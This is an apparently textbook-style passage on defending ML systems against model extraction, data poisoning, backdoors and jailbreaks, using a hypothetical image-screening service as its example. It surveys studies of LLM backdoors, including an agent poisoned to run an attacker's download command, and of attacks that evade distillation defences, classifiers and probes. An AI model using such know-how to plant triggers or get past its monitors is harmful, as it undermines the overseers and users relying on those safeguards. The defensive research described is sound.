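| Information laundering | Wrong answers | Train on many noisy answers |
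| Detection of extraction | False alarms and wrongful bans | Spread the queries and mix them with normal traffic |

The screening service already returns only labels and limits uploads, which is a sensible start. It should not deliberately alter decisions about whether to publish a picture, because every reversed decision either blocks a legitimate upload or lets a prohibited one through.

### Large-scale copying of language models in 2026

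Companies that sell access to language models face extraction on a much larger scale. The usual method is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. It also has legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of a company's own model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. It also said its defences can make copied models perform worse, but it published no measurements of either effect.

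Later that February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and account data that matched particular employees. The announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier allegations against DeepSeek had drawn a rebuttal.

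A limit per customer isn't enough. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. At the screening service's limit of 50 uploads a day, a network of that size could collect a million labels daily. Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise distillation and coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks and shared information with other companies. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which is some evidence that detection works. However, Anthropic gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or estimate of how much the defences reduced copying. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025.

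Independent tests give less reason for confidence in defences that alter answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluated nine configurations and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed that the assessment of one defence, antidistillation sampling, depends on how many queries the attacker can send, how much data they have and how they can use the interface.

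Antidistillation sampling alters a model's answers so that copies trained on them perform badly. Javaheri and colleagues found that the damage can disappear if the copier then trains the copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct attempts at problems with checkable answers. At settings that cut the original model's performance by 10% and 30%, copies trained on altered and unaltered answers performed almost equally well after this extra training. A stronger setting did lasting harm to the copy but cut the original's performance by 86%.

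They also tested the common practice of showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. A weak model expanded the summaries into full explanations, and the researchers trained a copy on those. After reinforcement learning, the copy performed about as well as one trained on the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. The experiments used only mathematical problems and copies with at most 3 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger models is uncertain.

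Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in examining groups of related queries, though they believe current systems mostly find attacks after they have happened. Google reports recognizing attacks in real time, which may be an exception. A narrower option is to refuse to answer questions in a few sensitive fields. Anthropic reportedly stopped a rival from copying Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills this way, but also refused some legitimate security researchers.

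## Screening training data and limiting the effect of poisoned examples

The screening service retrains its classifier on past uploads and the moderators' decisions about them. An attacker who gets pictures into that collection can change what the next version learns. Query limits and detectors don't prevent this, because they protect only the finished model.

### General damage and backdoors

Poisoned examples can make a model less accurate overall, and it can take only a few. If ninety-nine values are 10 and one is 1,010, their average is 20, so 1% of the data has doubled the result. Extreme points can similarly distort linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks on regression models for health care, loan assessment and property data, along with a defence that has a proven upper limit on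 the damage.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the poisoned share p of their training data grows. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly C × pᵃ, where C and a are fitted constants. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the stage of training. A team that tests with a lot of poison therefore can't assume that reducing the amount would reduce the damage as fast as the smooth theory predicts.

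A team can detect general damage by testing the model on trusted images, but a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images intact. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added a pixel or a small mark to CIFAR-10 pictures of one class, relabelled them as another and put them in the training data. One trigger was a brown pixel that looked like dirt on a car. With 250 poisoned pictures, equal to 5% of the target class, the network gave the attacker's label to about 90% of test pictures that carried the trigger. It still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test pictures correctly, as a network trained on clean data would.

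Checks on later inputs can miss a backdoor because a picture with a trigger needn't contain adversarial noise. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) taught a network to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it carried a sticky note. Slight blurring would probably leave the note visible and the wrong answer unchanged, so a detector that compares predictions before and after blurring would not flag the picture. The attacker also needs only one upload, so a detector that looks for sequences of similar queries would find none. If a detector's reference pictures come from the same poisoned collection, they may contain the trigger too.

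### Controlling where data comes from

Many image datasets are lists of web links, and the files behind the links can change after the curators have checked them. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put different images there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that such an attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for about $60. A team can prevent this by storing a hash of each file when it checks the data and rejecting later downloads that don't match.

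Attackers can also poison training data by posting in public comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

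The filters removed most planted comments, but they also removed all but 7.2% of genuine ones. They assessed the quality of whole pages rather than checking for poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Their estimate applies to one public set of filters, and other developers' filters may let through more or less.

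The screening service can record which account supplied each training picture and cap the number per account. An attacker who could otherwise supply 250 pictures in a day from five accounts would need 250 accounts under a cap of one picture each. Moderators choose the labels, so uploaders can't simply mislabel pictures, but some poisoning attacks work with correctly labelled pictures.

### Removing outliers

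If poisoned examples do get in, the team can look for examples that differ from the rest of their class. Tran and colleagues found that comparing raw pixels works poorly because ordinary pictures vary so much that the poisoned ones don't stand out. Chen and colleagues say that earlier outlier defences become much less effective without a trusted clean dataset. Some other defences measure how each training example affects the model's accuracy, but these miss backdoors because the defender has no test pictures with the trigger.

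Comparing pictures by a network's internal features can work better. One method removes a training picture if its label differs from those of its nearest neighbours. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), it caught over 99% of the poisoned pictures from two attacks on CIFAR-10 that use correctly labelled pictures. As with detectors for adversarial noise, success against known attacks is weak evidence that the method would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

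Outlier removal can also discard useful data. If only a few training pictures show forged documents, they may look like outliers among the prohibited images. Removing them would make the classifier worse at catching forgeries, so a moderator should review the images the filter flags before deleting them.

### Spectral signatures

A network that has learned a backdoor often represents poisoned pictures differently from clean ones with the same label. Tran and colleagues use this difference as follows:

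1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its internal features for every training picture.
2. For each label, subtract the average features from those of each picture.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. A sufficiently distinct poisoned group stretches the data along this direction.
4. Score each picture by the square of its distance from the average along v. A picture 1 unit away scores 1, and one 12 units away scores 144.
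5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this often removed all the poison. The new network misclassified pictures with the trigger at a rate within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. However, the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so has to remove pictures from all ten. Allowing for 250 poisoned pictures per label means removing 375 from each, or 3,750 in total. If only one label contains poison, at least 3,500 of them are clean.

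Tran and colleagues also proved that the method is sure to separate the groups if neither has a standard deviation above σ in any direction and their averages are at least √(6/p) × σ apart, where p is the poisoned share. That distance is about 11σ at p = 5% and about 35σ at 0.5%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the poison gets rarer, but the method may still work when the groups are closer.

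Other attacks leave little separation between poisoned and clean examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The experimenters specified which class to examine and had the defence flag 135 pictures, but it found none of the poisoned pictures in most tests and almost half of them in the best one.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues use the same difference in features, but they split the pictures with each label into two clusters, based on the activity of the network's last hidden layer reduced to fewer numbers. In their experiments, this almost always separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

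The clustering program makes two groups even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest several tests:

- Compare the sizes. Clean data tends to split roughly in half, whereas poison forms a small cluster.
- Measure how well two clusters fit the data. A poor fit suggests that there is only one natural group.
- Train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. If it labels 20 of 300 supposed speed limits as speed limits and 270 as stop signs, the cluster is probably poison.

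A person can also look at the average picture in each cluster. In the traffic-sign experiment, one cluster labelled "speed limit" plainly showed stop signs with sticky notes.

Subtle triggers weaken this method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean features don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Check Your Other Door!* (2021) hid triggers in an image's frequencies instead of in particular pixels. With 0.4% of the data poisoned, both activation clustering and spectral signatures failed to detect the poisoned examples.

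An attacker can also try to remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022) describes poisoning attacks that do this and got past existing defences that rely on the separation. Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

### Testing the finished model for triggers

A team that buys its model from a supplier may never see the training data, but it can search the model for a backdoor trigger, which is called trigger inversion. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) describes an early method called Neural Cleanse. For each label, it uses gradients to find a small change that makes the model assign that label to pictures. If most labels require changing about 60 pixels but one requires only 4, that label probably has a backdoor.

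Neural Cleanse can fail if the trigger is large. It suits models with many labels, but the screening service has only two. Neither label's result can be an outlier relative to the other, so the team would need clean models for comparison.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on such tests. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computation. Statistical analysis of the model's parameters was faster and worked best on small models when reference models were available for comparison. Methods for images often failed on text without substantial changes.

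Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. A network may learn by itself to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut too. Even after a trigger is found, nobody has a reliable way to remove the backdoor completely without harming the model. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

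Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned text from a language model, then looks for recurring phrases that could be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it recovered a working trigger from most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that some backdoors have no single phrase to recover because the trigger consists of fragments spread over a conversation.

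Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with enough labelled examples can feasibly reconstruct any trigger rule planted only through the labels of poisoned data. The attacker has to teach the rule to a model from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples of triggered and normal inputs can run the same training and learn it too. However, those examples are hard to get before an attack. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the model's parameters, as a dishonest supplier could.

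### A guarantee from partitions and votes

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each and returns the label with the most votes. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding one example never moves another to a different part. Each classifier's training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds.

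An added example therefore changes one part, one classifier and at most one vote. At worst, a vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose 210 classifiers vote 150 to 60 to block a picture. After r poisoned examples, the worst possible result is 150 − r against 60 + r. "Prohibited" stays ahead as long as:

150 − r > 60 + r, so r < 45

The decision withstands 44 poisoned examples. With 45, the vote is tied at 105 each, so the decision withstands 45 if the service breaks ties in favour of "prohibited". Removing an example also counts as one change. Altering one counts as two, because the old version may leave one part and the new version enter another, so the guarantee covers 22 altered examples.

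The team can use this result without having clean data. If the vote is 150 to 60 after training on data with up to 44 poisoned additions, training without those additions would have produced the same decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained without the poisoned data.

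The cost is that each classifier learns from very little. Levine and Feizi report these results for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10:

| Parts | Pictures per part | Clean accuracy | Added or removed pictures that at least half of test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None, because under half are correct to begin with |

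The ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues tested had a different design and were 92% to 93% accurate. If the screening service lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, it would make 220,000 more mistakes a day. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from small samples. With 3,000 parts, accuracy was 93.36% and half of the test digits withstood 509 changes.

The method is more practical if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest labeller might. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the pictures without labels, and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half of the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels.

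*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. There may be little more to gain, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting over partitions is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

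### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

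The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples also largely determined success in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

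This is a problem for defences that assume a fixed poisoned percentage. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents and assumes that at most 0.1% are poisoned. Spectral signatures would then remove 390,000 documents to catch 250 poisoned ones, and might still miss them. At a poisoned share of one in a million, the guarantee by Tran and colleagues requires the clean and poisoned groups to be about 2,450 standard deviations apart. Adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack either, and if the data comes from the open web, it gives attackers more places to plant documents.

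Developers can set a better target for a filter by counting poisoned documents. Removing 150 of 250 would leave 100, the number that failed to poison the model. But if the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to catch 96% of them to leave 100. The protection from voting over partitions is measured in examples, but withstanding 250 poisoned examples would take at least 500 separately trained models, which is impractical for large language models.

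Souly and colleagues did not establish whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Two studies from mid-2026 found that clean training can remove much of the effect of poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival by poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison made the model favour that company 19.0 percentage points more often, but only 2.6 points more often after fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model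 to favour better answers, deactivated a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had planted.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor survived later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". The agent with 4 billion parameters issued the download-and-run command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of such requests, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. The poison didn't reduce the models' scores on ordinary tests.

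The wording of the poison may explain part of the disagreement. The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, such as in a note about a software change. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. Graf and colleagues had also planted questions with answers. A filter that looks for text resembling a chat would therefore miss documents that state the rule as a fact, which are the more dangerous form.

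The attack's success also depends on the number of poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The main experiments used 200 times as much poison, or about 500,000 documents of the same length. At the 0.13% survival rate for web comments, an attacker would have to target nearly 400 million pages for that many to survive. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a backdoor that produces gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few can make an agent run a harmful command reliably. Since the attack grew stronger with model size, the results for small models may understate the risk for larger ones. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop the harm even if the poison got through every filter.

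## Combining layers and testing the combination

A team that filters training data and checks an agent's commands is using a layered defence. Each layer may catch what another misses, but the benefit depends on how the system combines the layers' decisions and how often the layers fail on the same inputs.

### Joining two detectors

Suppose the screening service has two detectors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It could flag a picture when either detector raises an alarm, or only when both do. It could also build a cascade, in which one detector checks every picture and passes the doubtful ones to a second detector, which needs more computation, for the final decision.

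If the detectors' errors are independent, multiplication gives the combined rates:

any: detection = 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, false alarms = 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

both: detection = 0.95² = 90.25%, false alarms = 0.01² = 0.01%

With 100 attacks among a million daily uploads, $0.50 per review and an undefended loss of $1,800 a day, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Net saving a day |
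|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | −$3,337 |
| Any | 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% | −$8,203 |
| Both | 90 | 100 | 47% | $1,529 |

Requiring both alarms to go off lets about five more attacks through each day but removes 99% of the false alarms. The "any" rule makes more sense where inputs are few and a single miss could be disastrous, such as at the door of a secure building.

A cascade can make the same decisions as the "both" rule at a lower cost by running the second detector only on the 10,094 pictures that the first one flags. If the second detector costs $0.001 per picture, running it costs about $10 a day instead of $1,000.

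### Errors that the detectors share

The 47% figure depends on independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that examine the same input:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for two defences that always fail together. The formula works for misses and for false alarms. If the same ρ applies to both, the pair of detectors performs like this:

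| ρ | "Any": detection / false alarms | "Both": detection / false alarms | "Both": share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.75% / 1.99% | 90.25% / 0.01% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% / 1.89% | 90.7% / 0.11% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% / 1.50% | 92.6% / 0.51% | 2% |
| 1 | 95% / 1% | 95% / 1% | 0.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the false alarms under the "both" rule by eleven. A correlation of this size is plausible because a blurred screenshot may be unusual enough to set off both detectors. The team can check for it without any adversarial examples by running both detectors on 100,000 clean uploads. About 10 pictures will set off both detectors if the errors are independent, compared with about 109 if the correlation is 0.1.

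The ρ measured on past attacks is weak evidence of how the pair will perform against an attacker who knows the rule. Under the "both" rule, the attacker only has to evade one detector. If a tailored attack gets past that detector 90% of the time, the pair catches at most 10% of such attacks, whatever the other detector does. Under the "any" rule, the same picture has to evade both detectors, which is harder only if the changes that evade one tend to trigger the other.

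### The 2017 test of combined defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences could produce a strong one. They took 100 random test images, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for the smallest change that would defeat the complete defence. The attacker knew how every component worked.

They tested three combinations. The first, feature squeezing, combined reduced colour levels with smoothing. The second combined a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of attack. The third combined unrelated detectors by Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their colleagues under the "any" rule.

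| Combination | Data | Average L2 change with no defence | With the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image. On MNIST, reducing the colour levels alone already required an average change of 3.86, and adding smoothing raised this by only 23%. On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared weaker than colour reduction alone, which required a change of 0.945, probably because the search in the colour-reduction test was poor. An image that passes the combined check will usually fool the colour-reduced version too, so smaller changes that defeat colour reduction must have existed.

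He and colleagues also checked whether attacks built against one of the three detectors fooled the others. Attacks on Gong's and Metzen's detectors fooled Feinman's density-based detector 96% and 92% of the time, so Feinman's added little to either. Attacks on Feinman's detector fooled Gong's only 21% of the time and Metzen's 18%. But an attack aimed at all three together needed a change of just 0.18, which people still couldn't see, so those two low figures didn't show that the detectors complemented each other well.

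### Larger ensembles and hardened models

Meng, Su and colleagues, in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, replied that weak defences can be effective together if they are numerous and varied enough. Each member of their ensemble transforms the image in its own way and passes it to a classifier trained on images transformed the same way. The ensemble then combines the predictions, for instance by majority vote. According to *ATHENA* (2020), a version of the same work, it is hard to find two or three transformations that work against every kind of attack, but a larger and more varied set can handle the attacks that a few would miss.

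This reasonably explains why small combinations fail. However, covering more known attacks does not guarantee that the ensemble will resist an attack designed for all its members. An attacker who knows the members can average the gradient over them, as with random resizing. The service also has to run every member on every upload.

The case for pairing a detector with a hardened classifier is clearer, because hardening can make the detector's task easier. Adversarial training, for example, cut the certified margin detector's false alarms by about two thirds. The gain from pairing them still depends on whether the detector and the classifier fail on the same images.

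Suppose a hardened classifier stops 60 of the service's 100 daily attacks, and a detector catches 80% of attacks in general. If the two defenses fail independently, 8 attacks get through. But an image that fooled a hardened classifier may be harder to detect. If the detector catches only half of the remaining 40 attacks, 20 get through. The team should therefore measure the detector on images that fooled the hardened classifier.

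### Layers around a language model

Language models now provide some of the most detailed public evidence on layered defences. A company first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. An input classifier then checks each prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer. Afterwards, the company monitors for misuse and may close an account if it finds any.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", which is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

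The researchers took a sample of prompts from human attacks on a prototype and measured how many succeeded as they added layers:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Trained refusal | 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. The testers had written these prompts to get past a model that already had trained refusal, which makes refusal look nearly useless here. They had also changed the meaning of many questions, which probably explains why even the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts.

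In the human test, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. On automated attacks that included techniques absent from its training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The system with this low refusal rate is therefore not the one used in the long human test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had turned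 up one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a field.

### A cheaper successor

Further tests showed that attackers could exploit the fact that inputs and outputs were checked separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two checks with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but needed 50% more compute.

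To reduce computation, they built a cascade in which a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides these cases using a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

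| System | Compute relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final system's rate of serious vulnerabilities is about a quarter of the first system's, but the counts are so small that a gap this large in the final system's favour would occur by chance about one time in seven if the two were equally vulnerable. The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when their results are pooled, giving 8 vulnerabilities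 in 993,000 attempts. The comparison is also limited because the tests offered different bounties and the systems protected different models.

The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model. Its announcement also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the newer comparison, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

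The classifier worked better with the probe than with a second classifier, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's. The formula gives a better result when this correlation, ρ, is low. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a fixed collection of human attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed let an attack adapt to a simpler probe on an older open model, the probe stopped none of the attacks, even though it could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 93%. The attacks had moved the probe's score into the normal range.

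Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI, also tested versions of Anthropic's system. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreaks for the final version after about 1,736 hours of testing.

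### Stacks tested against persistent attackers

Smaller studies of open models give less encouraging results. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) combines two existing defences. The first marks the user's message as untrusted and restates the model's safety rules. The second has the same model review its answer in a fresh context before releasing it.

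On Qwen2.5-7B, the combination cut the success rate of fixed attack prompts from 34.0% to 9.7%. When attackers had ten adaptive attempts per request, they succeeded on 45.0% of requests, compared with 74.3% without a defence. Most of the increase from 9.7% to 45.0% came from repeated attempts, since attackers who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests. The defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0% to 25.6% on a second model.

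Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the older Vicuna-7B model. Against one attack, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Voting over altered copies of the prompt cut it to 65%, and the other five safeguards had no clear effect. A different attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, despite having a thirtieth of the search budget.

They also looked for pairs of safeguards that failed on different requests. Some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence, so failures overlap even when two safeguards work differently. To estimate this overlap, the researchers ran the same attack twice on the undefended model and found a correlation of 0.62 between the runs. No pair of safeguards had a correlation that differed from 0.62 by more than the measurement error. This gives no support for multiplying the safeguards' failure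 rates as if they were independent, though it doesn't prove that the safeguards share a flaw.

The researchers calculated from each layer's separate refusal rate that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Those prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Similar calculations overestimated the stack's resistance to attack wherever the data were precise enough to tell.

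### Monitoring and account action

A layer that runs after the model replies can't prevent the first harmful response, but it can use more evidence and limit further harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation after replying. The model outputs the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

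On Claude Fable 5, with false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of diversity. A 1% false-positive rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is why the priority score matters.

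Some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports on a trial product that looks for patterns of such misuse while conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This addresses a conflict between monitoring and privacy, since some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep their data.

Closing attackers' accounts makes it harder for them to retry. If the screening service catches 90.25% of attacks, each account is closed after its first confirmed attack, and attempts are independent, an attacker needs about ten accounts for each success. Anthropic says it also uses what it learns from disrupted operations to strengthen its other safeguards and shares intelligence with authorities and other companies. It has not published how often users return under new names after their accounts are closed.

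### Choosing and ordering layers

A team should start with the threats and choose defenses for each one. The screening service needs a hardened classifier against evasion, query limits against extraction and caps on each account's contribution against poisoning. These layers don't multiply each other's protection, because a query limit does nothing about a backdoor already in the model. A second layer against the same threat is worth adding if it uses different evidence. For language models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes, at minimum, independent input and output filters and monitors of the model's internal signals. It also recommends that filters consider the whole conversation.

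Automatic checks that take little compute usually come first and human review last. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that cleans up the text, rejects requests that match known attack patterns and then runs the model, so a rejected request needs no further processing.

If an early check clears an attack, no later check can catch it. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, which accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers removed the classifier and protected every request. Anthropic's cascade also relies on its first stage, but its designers set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This was workable because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

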